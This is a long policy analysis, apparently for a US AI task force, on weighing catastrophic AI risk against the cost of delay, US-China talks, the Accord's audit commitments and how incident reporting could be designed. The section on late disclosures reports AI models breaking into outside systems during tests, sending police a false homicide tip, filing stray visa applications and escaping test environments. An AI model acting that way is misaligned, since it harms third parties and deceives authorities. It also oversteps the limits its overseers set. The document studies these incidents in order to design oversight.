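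A probability yardstick works badly for catastrophes if its lowest band, "remote chance", runs from zero to about 5%. A disaster with a one in 10,000 chance would get the same label as one with a one in 20 chance, which is 500 times as likely. An AI risk register needs several bands below 5%, even if task force members argue about which to use.

Expert elicitation can help choose between them. The organisers ask each specialist separately for probabilities, show the specialists one another's reasons, let them revise, and then report the spread as well as the average. This exposes disagreements that a committee's agreed wording would hide. But the result depends heavily on who takes part. People who study AI catastrophe probably chose the field because they were worried, and executives have a stake in seeming calm. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good forecasts, as AISI's prediction about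 its own test shows.

A task force can use scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. Bengio and colleagues use four OECD scenarios for AI progress, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. A task force can check how each proposal would perform in all four and drop any that makes sense only if progress stalls. The weakness of scenarios is that readers remember the most vivid one and start to treat it as the most likely.

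A government can also require a developer to submit a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. An independent reviewer looks for flaws in the argument. Operators of nuclear plants in Britain already submit safety cases. The approach suits a technology that changes quickly, because the regulator doesn't have to predict every way a product might fail.

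For frontier models, however, the effect of requiring safety cases would depend almost entirely on the standard of proof. According to Bengio and colleagues, even developers often can't explain a model's behaviour or demonstrate that particular failures won't occur, so a strict standard might amount to a ban and a lenient one might produce only paperwork. The Force can't require safety cases, but it could ask one company to write a trial version for a single danger, such as theft of the model, and publish the reviewers' findings.

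### An example with invented numbers

Analysts can put all the risks on one scale by calculating expected loss, which is the chance of a harm multiplied by its cost. Take two examples with hypothetical figures. If AI-assisted ransomware has a 20% chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss, its expected loss is $1 billion a year. If an AI catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, and experts put its yearly chance anywhere between 0.01% and 5%, its expected loss is between $200 million and $100 billion a year.

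| Harm | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 20% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Catastrophe, lowest estimate | 0.01% | $2 trillion | $0.2 billion |
| Catastrophe, break-even with ransomware | 0.05% | $2 trillion | $1 billion |
| Catastrophe, 10% over a decade | about 1% | $2 trillion | about $21 billion |
| Catastrophe, highest estimate | 5% | $2 trillion | $100 billion |

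Catastrophe deserves either a fifth of the attention that ransomware gets or 100 times as much, depending on which estimate of its probability is used. The ranking changes at a probability of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and nobody has good enough evidence to say whether the true figure is higher or lower. Any ranking of the two harms therefore rests on a guess, and a report that ranks them should make that clear.

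Task force members who disagree completely about extinction can still agree on a good deal. If a measure costs $60 million a year and reduces ransomware losses by 10%, it saves $100 million a year, without counting any reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Faster repair of security flaws might be such a measure.

For a measure that helps only against catastrophe, the report can give the break-even chance, meaning how likely a catastrophe must be for the measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a measure costs $500 million a year and would prevent a quarter of such disasters. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of one is above 0.1%. A president can then see how likely he would have to think a catastrophe is to approve the measure, which is more useful than a label such as "high priority". The report can also recommend research to narrow the range of estimates, which is most valuable when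 a plausible result would change the decision.

Fist and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose a different filter for policy under this kind of uncertainty. They would back a measure only if it:

- targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risk never appears
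- doesn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoids creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse

They believe 23 measures pass. The condition about cost matters most, because it removes the need to know the probability. But it also favours cheap measures, which will not be enough if the chance of catastrophe is 5% a year. Applying the filter also still requires political judgment. One of their seven areas is a longer American lead over China, and someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger would hardly call that low-regret.

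Some critics say expected-loss reasoning gives too much weight to remote disasters. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it outranks every ordinary problem, so whoever imagines the worst disaster sets the agenda. Extinction makes this worse because no dollar figure for it is credible. A partial answer is to count a catastrophe only when someone can describe each step that leads to it and offer some evidence for each.

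Others object that an average gives too little weight to ruin. The government can absorb a $5 billion loss every five years or so. It can't treat a catastrophe as an annual cost of $21 billion, because the whole loss would come at once and might leave no survivors. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they will get back. This objection seems the stronger one for irreversible harms. It justifies paying more than the expected loss, but it doesn't establish how much more.

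Regulation can also cause harm, by delaying useful products or giving officials powers that they later abuse, and the probabilities of those harms are uncertain too. A report that estimates the expected losses from AI should also estimate those from its own recommendations.

### What the three areas leave out

PCAST's areas cover sudden harms better than gradual ones such as unemployment. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* calls the Force's focus on threats a fine starting place, but the article is concerned with the people whose work AI disrupts. Bengio and colleagues also count harm to the labour market among AI's main risks, although the evidence they had at the time showed no effect on total employment.

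Ordinary unreliability could also be overlooked. In one cited study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Such errors don't involve hackers, pathogens or an AI escaping control, but PCAST could address them under "accountability" if it reads the word broadly.

PCAST's subjects also leave out civil liberties, which some of the measures against cyber risk affect. Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified standard to decide which models are dangerous enough for special treatment. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives outside researchers no way to check whether the agency applies the standard consistently. She accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the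 government can detect. This justifies hiding the test questions, but not obviously how many models the NSA tested or how many it designated for special treatment.

Bengio argues that concentrated power deserves more attention. He told Transformer that companies could use AI to build or protect monopolies, and politicians could use it to strengthen their hold on power against opponents. His concern overlaps with model control more than PCAST's wording suggests. Some researchers fear that a small group inside a company or government could secretly train a model to serve its own interests, and so gain influence wherever people used that model. Other researchers expect ordinary security to prevent this. If it doesn't, even a perfectly controlled model could be dangerous, because the wrong people would control it.

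An inquiry that looks only at control could make that danger worse. Suppose it recommends letting only three heavily guarded companies train the most capable models. Thieves and careless developers would have fewer opportunities, but three chief executives and the officials who supervise them would have far more power over everyone else. The Force will see that trade-off only if someone has the job of pointing it out. No one has that job under PCAST's three subjects or the reported division of work among the Force's leaders.

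## Weighing the opportunities and the cost of delay

The Force is reportedly chartered to consider excessive regulation, so its members need to estimate what restraint costs. They can estimate the cost of a rule that delays a new model by multiplying the model's yearly benefit by the length of the delay in years and by the share of the benefit that is delayed. If a model would bring Americans $120 billion of benefits a year, holding it back for a month costs about $10 billion. If half its users can start at once, the cost falls to $5 billion.

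Delaying a new model withholds only its improvement over the old one, which people can keep using in the meantime. Most of the postponed benefits still arrive eventually, though not for patients who die waiting. The difficult part is estimating how much benefit the improvement would bring each year.

### Measured gains and projected ones

Some of the best measurements of AI's benefits come from medicine, where researchers run randomised trials. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers and did 44% less screen reading, according to results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The AI in that trial was a specialised image reader, which a review of frontier models would not have delayed, so a task force would be wrong to count its benefits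 as losses from such a review.

The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 71-patient trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small and larger ones take years. If the queue for trials is the bottleneck, discovering drugs faster would mostly mean that they wait longer to be tested.

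Evidence on productivity at work is more mixed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains among novices. METR, by contrast, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on projects they knew well. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date. The programmers also believed that AI had made them 20% faster, a finding that may have held up better.

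Evidence that AI improves government services should be treated with caution because much of it comes from asking employees. Britain's Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product that year and found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity. Employees may have spent the saved time on work that nobody measured, or they may have overestimated how much time they saved.

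The best public measurements in defence concern software rather than combat. In DARPA's 2025 competition, the finalists' systems repaired 43 of the flaws the organisers had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. There is no comparable public figure for how much AI improves a military operation. The Force's members may have access to classified figures, but they should ask whether anyone compared units with AI to similar units without it.

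Projections of AI's effect on the whole economy differ widely. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise global output by 7% over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, put the gain in US productivity at no more than 0.66% over a similar period. These figures measure somewhat different things and both predate today's models, but a tenfold gap is too large to treat either as the established cost of delay. A task force could report both and say which of its recommendations would change if the higher one were right.

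### The argument from competition with China

Clayton makes the usual argument against delay, that coming second is itself a risk. The reasoning is that advanced AI brings military and economic power, that a lead may grow once AI speeds up AI research, and that, as Kupor argues, rivals will continue whatever the United States does. If so, a country that slowed down alone would lose power without making anyone safer. Bessent makes a defensive version of this argument in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, calling the American lead the best protection against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

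The Force will probably have to apply this argument. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the Force to assess whether the industry's own safety standards could weaken America's position against China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

How much delay is acceptable depends on the size of the country's lead, which is in dispute. In September, Trump put it at a year or more and added that some people say two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Haigh estimated a gap of four to six months for downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese. At METR's doubling time, a six-month lead means a time horizon about three times as long,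 and a two-year lead means one about 100 times as long.

The lower figures seem better supported because they come from comparisons of models rather than from a president's praise for his country's progress. They may still understate the lead if American companies are holding back stronger models than their Chinese rivals.

The United States has a clearer advantage in chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making them. Before Washington tightened its rules in November, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The United States can try to close both channels, which together would have supplied almost 40% of the total.

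Even a six-month lead is long enough to allow a 30-day review. If every American model came out 30 days late, the lead in released models would shrink by 30 days in total, however many models were reviewed. During the review, the developer could keep using the model for its own research, and the Pentagon could start using it. A pause in training, by contrast, would keep shrinking the lead for as long as it lasted. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a long pause than against a short review, and a report that treats both as "slowing down" will overstate the harm from a review.

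One reply to the argument is that racing endangers both countries. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can each gain speed by giving up safety. In the model, the fastest team wins, and the more safety it has given up, the more likely a disaster that hurts everyone. Teams take more risks when they strongly want to keep a rival from winning, and when giving up safety affects the outcome more than skill does. The danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to give up safety to catch up.

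The model leaves out many factors, such as customers abandoning an unsafe product. It also partly supports the case for a large American lead, since a team far ahead has time to be careful. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of that time to work on safety, and Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The other reply is that the two countries could agree on limits and verify compliance. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of chips that few companies can make, and inspectors could count those chips. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips store occasional snapshots of the model in training, so that inspectors could later test whether a developer had described its work truthfully. Such a system would miss training done on smuggled chips or with methods efficient enough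 to need few chips. Both governments would also worry about inspectors stealing secrets. Verification looks feasible for the largest training runs, but nobody has tried it between rivals. The Force could recommend a trial at an American data centre, which would be inexpensive and would not require handing anything over to China.

### What the two governments have told each other

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, warn each other of accidents and keep humans in charge, but there is no public way to check whether they do. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They added a channel for reporting AI incidents when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

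The American and Chinese accounts of their AI dialogue differ even on the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The ministry calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

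On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing before release. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

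Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but gives no specific military limit.

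The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The difference matters because a single approval could cover thousands of decisions by machines. The article also notes that Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Compared with that agreement, the new understanding would be broader but, for now, vaguer.

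At the same summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or timetable. The two leaders are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

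None of this yet limits what a Chinese developer may build, so it gives the Force no reason to expect Chinese restraint, but it weakens the claim that China will refuse to discuss the subject. The incident channel also depends on work the Force is already doing, because Washington can't promptly warn Beijing about an American model if the company that made it waits weeks to tell Washington.

### Jobs and electricity

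National employment totals can hide losses among particular groups of workers. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and consider AI a possible cause.

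The fall of 700,000 was counted, but the 1.5 million figure assumes the old trend would have continued. Neither number shows that AI was responsible. April 2023 was only a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, too soon for many employers to have replaced anyone with it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing workers whom AI affects to different degrees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, after controlling for firm-wide changes. This does not prove that AI caused the decline, but high interest rates alone would not obviously hit a firm's youngest programmers harder than its older ones.

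A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, which depend on past wages. Cheaper legal advice for millions of people doesn't make up for her lost opportunity, and a 30-day review wouldn't help her much. The job figures are therefore a better argument for training or income support than for delaying models. Kupor, who handles employment issues for the Force, could ask for estimates by age and occupation before anyone adds up the national benefit.

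The benefits and burdens of data centres fall in different places. On 3 November 2026, voters opposed them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. The results show that many affected communities consider data centres a bad deal. They don't show what the country as a whole thinks, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, and they aren't evidence that data centres raised anyone's bills.

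Evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. The independent monitor of PJM, a power grid that serves 13 states and Washington, calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one yearly auction for generating capacity. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, states where electricity demand grew tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed costs. Both findings can be true, because new demand helps other customers when a grid has spare capacity but hurts them when capacity runs short.

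Seven technology companies signed a voluntary pledge in March to pay for the power and infrastructure their data centres need, according to MeriTalk. After the elections, Trump advised communities to "make them pay", but not to shut the centres out. He also said he would not allow American companies to build the centres abroad, which would put more of the burden on American towns. If the companies paid in full, the price of AI would include the local cost, and the national estimate would be more accurate.

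### A break-even example with invented numbers

The expected-loss method used for risks also works for a review before release. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a review of one model costs $10 billion in delayed benefits and could avert a $1 trillion loss. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than

$10 billion / $1 trillion = 0.01, or one percentage point.

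Cutting the chance from 3% to 1.5% would be enough, but cutting it to only 2.5% would not. If the chance started below 1%, even a perfect review would lose more than it saved. The table shows how the break-even point changes.

| Cost of the review | Reduction needed for a $1 trillion loss | Reduction needed for a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| $10 billion | 1 point | 0.1 points |
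| $50 billion | 5 points | 0.5 points |

One percentage point is a large reduction in the risk of catastrophe for a single review to achieve. If companies release 20 major models a year, reviewing all of them at $10 billion each would cost $200 billion, and every review would have to achieve the full reduction to justify its cost. Few people who worry about catastrophe think that every release carries a risk that large. This supports short reviews, limited to models that exceed a capability threshold. Giving hospitals and power companies early access would lower the cost further.

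The calculation leaves out several factors that could reverse its conclusion. A review can miss the danger and create false confidence. It can't prevent harm that happens before release, such as theft of the model or its escape during testing. Delay may also add to the risk if it keeps defenders from using the model to repair their systems, or if it lets a less careful developer get ahead. But a review may find faults while they are easy to fix, and it may make hospitals and banks more willing to use the model.

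The comparison also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Most of the $10 billion loss might fall on software companies that get a useful tool a month late, while the $1 trillion loss might fall on people who never used the model and had no say in its release.

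## Deciding what companies must report and who checks them

Many of the AI incidents that alarmed Washington in 2026 happened while companies were testing models or using them internally, so a review before release would have missed them. The government often learned of them weeks or months later. The Force therefore has to work out how officials can learn sooner about problems inside AI companies, and how outsiders can tell whether the companies' safeguards work. Six companies have already made commitments in the Accord that would partly address these questions.

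### What the Accord promises

The Accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

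Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
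- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure said this structure mirrors how organisations already manage financial and cybersecurity risk. It is a sensible structure to copy, but the Accord has no equivalent of the rules for bank auditors, who need a licence, follow published standards and can lose their careers if they approve false accounts. The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing, as Business Standard points out. It also sets no qualifications for auditors, doesn't require anyone to publish the findings and has no penalty for a broken promise. A company could hire an inexperienced firm, let it examine one control for a week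 and show the resulting letter only to its board without clearly breaking its promise.

The signatories, including Trump, agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", although Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. The Force could cite his agreement if it wants to recommend a law based on the four layers.

The September text contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the Force on 3 December. The table gives the White House's wording as CNA (2026) reported it, except for the roadmap commitment. For that, it uses the fuller version in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report on the same statement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

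| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" |
| 31 December 2026 | announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls", which are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" |
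| 31 January 2027 | have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
| 31 January 2027 | each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" and "review its compliance with the Accord" |

These commitments are weaker than they first appear. The companies have to produce only a plan for technical controls by the end of December, not the controls, and the board meeting is only an aim. They also have to hire auditors up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

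The Force is due to report on 12 February, twelve days after the last of these deadlines, so it will probably have no audit results to assess. It could still ask each company for its contract with the auditor. The contract would show what the auditor may examine, how long the work will take and who may read the findings, which is most of what the Accord does not specify.

### How late the news came

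On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not notice them until about three months later. It began reviewing its records on 23 July, found signs of the problem and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, a week before it told the public.

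The company then searched 481 million transcripts and reported four such cases in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company notified everyone affected.

A further report on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described milder behaviour, some of it on federal, state and local government websites. In one case, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model submitted the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police department's system had marked the message as spam, so no detective acted on it, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable". Models also submitted 20 incomplete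 visa applications through a State Department form, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

Other companies have had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and later said that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce spotted a failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents that apparently belonged to OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Exact dates are harder to find for these cases than for Anthropic's, but CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

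The number of disclosures does not mean that Anthropic's models behave worst, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more problems than a company that searches none.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day of Anthropic's October report, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with incidents involving their models. It is unclear what law would let officials enforce this. Emil Michael's reporting system is supposed to make the demand more precise, but no draft was public by early December. He mainly has to decide what triggers a report, how quickly it is due, who receives it, who may read it, what protection the reporter gets and what happens to a company that doesn't report.

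### What a reporting rule has to settle

Legislators in California and New York and regulators in Europe have already decided what companies must report and who checks them. California's 2025 law, SB 53, grew out of an expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). New York's RAISE Act is similar but stricter on several points. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code, but Meta declined.

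| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | Largely the same | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
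| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

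The threshold for reporting matters most, because no other part of the rule applies until an incident meets it. The threshold in California's SB 53 is too high to cover the recent hackings, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the agencies published broad recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November.

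A federal reporting rule could depend on what the model did instead of how much damage followed. For example, a company would have to report whenever one of its models entered or tried to enter someone else's computer system without permission, escaped a test environment or evaded the company's monitoring, and whenever anyone stole a model. The rule would have to cover models in testing and internal use, since most of the known incidents happened there. It would still not cover the Philadelphia tip, because the model didn't break into anything, but a further clause about false statements to public authorities would.

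If companies must report too broad a range of episodes, officials could receive more trivial reports than they can handle. Companies could put minor episodes, such as a model working around a limit on one of its own tools, in a monthly summary and send separate notices only for more serious ones.

The next choice is the deadline, which in California runs from the day the company discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The "reasonable belief" standard stops a company from postponing its report by continuing to investigate. But after three days the company may not know much. The EU code handles this well by asking for a short first report, updates at least every four weeks, and a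 final report that includes the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Anthropic told the Force about its latest incidents on 9 October, eleven days after it found the police tip. That would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip, which made up most of the delay. A rule should also require companies to search their records of tests and internal use on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two weeks. Each report should give the date of discovery as well as the date of the incident, so that officials can see how long the company took to notice it. The form that SB 53 prescribes, reprinted by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the date of the incident but not the date of discovery.

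Companies should send incident reports to a permanent agency, since the Force may dissolve after delivering its own report. The June order's clearinghouse isn't enough on its own because it handles software flaws. CAISI is the best candidate because its staff understand models. It could alert CISA when a model attacks a bank or a power company. The agency should also accept reports from the public, as California does, because outside researchers found some incidents first. The company should have to warn the victim directly, whoever receives the report. SB 53's section on incident reports doesn't require this.

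Confidentiality makes companies more candid but leaves the public knowing less. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will instead publish an annual summary without company names. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first summary's due date as 1 January 2027, six weeks before the Force's deadline. That summary may contain little because the threshold for reporting is high. Removing names also protects a company less when there are only a handful of developers and most have been in the news. A federal rule could keep the details secret until the company and the victim have fixed the weakness. It could then require publication of an account that names the company, say after 90 days, unless officials give a specific reason to wait.

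### Protection and punishment

A company's lawyers will ask whether its report could be used as evidence against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly addresses this concern by protecting companies from lawsuits when they follow its rules for monitoring their own systems for threats and sharing information about those threats with the government or each other. It also restricts how the government can use that information to regulate the companies that share it.

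The act lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and is due to expire again in December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Renewal would help a utility that wants to describe an attack on its network, but it would do much less for an AI company whose own model caused the problem. A false police tip, for example, is not really information about a cyber threat. Michael's reporting system therefore needs its own protection whether or not Congress renews the act.

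That protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes. If a company tells CAISI promptly that its model broke into a hospital's network, the FTC should not be able to use the report in a case against the company. But the hospital should still be able to sue, and the FTC should be able to build a case from other evidence. Otherwise companies could escape responsibility for an incident by reporting it first.

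Employees also need protection, because they may know about an incident that their managers would rather not report. *SB 53* requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. Its special protections now cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who comes across an incident during other work may not qualify. The staff of an outside testing company probably wouldn't qualify either, although a partner's staff built the tests in which all four of the cases Anthropic reported in September occurred. A federal rule could protect anyone who reports in good faith, whoever employs them.

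Fines in the two states are small for the biggest companies. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year earns $1 million in less than an hour, while a fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's higher maximum applies only to repeat violations. A company may fear the publicity more than the fine, but the penalty for not reporting should still be much larger than the likely cost of reporting, or the company will be better off keeping quiet. The heaviest penalties should fall on companies that conceal an incident, and an honest report that turns out to be incomplete should carry no penalty.

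### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

The Force could start a voluntary reporting system within weeks, without Congress, and change its definitions whenever a new kind of incident appears. Engineers may also speak more freely to an agency that can't punish their employer. Anthropic's disclosures show that a company will sometimes publish embarrassing facts before federal law requires it.

The same disclosures show the problem with relying on voluntary reporting. Anthropic searched its records, published what it found and received a public rebuke from the White House, while a competitor that never searched avoided such criticism. If the government can punish companies for what they disclose but not for what they fail to disclose, fewer of them will search. A legal duty both to search and to report would put careful and careless companies on a more equal footing.

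Some people who are wary of detailed regulation still support mandatory transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls it the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to produce evidence for later policy, but think the state still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

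Mandatory reporting has its own drawbacks. Lawyers will write the reports and admit as little as the law allows. A legal definition of a reportable incident is hard to update, and a company may argue that an incident fell just outside it. The duty to report may also lead companies to test their models less adventurously, so that they find fewer problems to report.

Aviation avoids much of this by using both systems. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their instructions for landing at Dulles airport, near Washington, and nearly hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential system through which pilots and others can report near misses to NASA. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally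 can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Airlines must still notify investigators immediately when a plane crashes.

NASA is a good recipient of pilots' reports partly because it cannot take away their licences, which supports sending AI companies' reports of near misses to CAISI rather than the FTC. The comparison is imperfect because a few AI companies are easier to identify than hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a pilot who ignores a danger may die as a result. But the division between mandatory and voluntary reporting suits AI well. The law would require companies to report break-ins, escapes and stolen models, and they could report near misses voluntarily and in confidence.

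The Force might not need Congress to make some federal reporting standards enforceable. SB 53 lets California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but if it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. Even nonbinding federal guidance could thus become enforceable under state law against any company that opted for it. This would work only if the Commerce Department or another agency wrote a strict enough standard and California agreed to designate it. Companies would have a reason to opt in if it let them file one set of forms instead of several.

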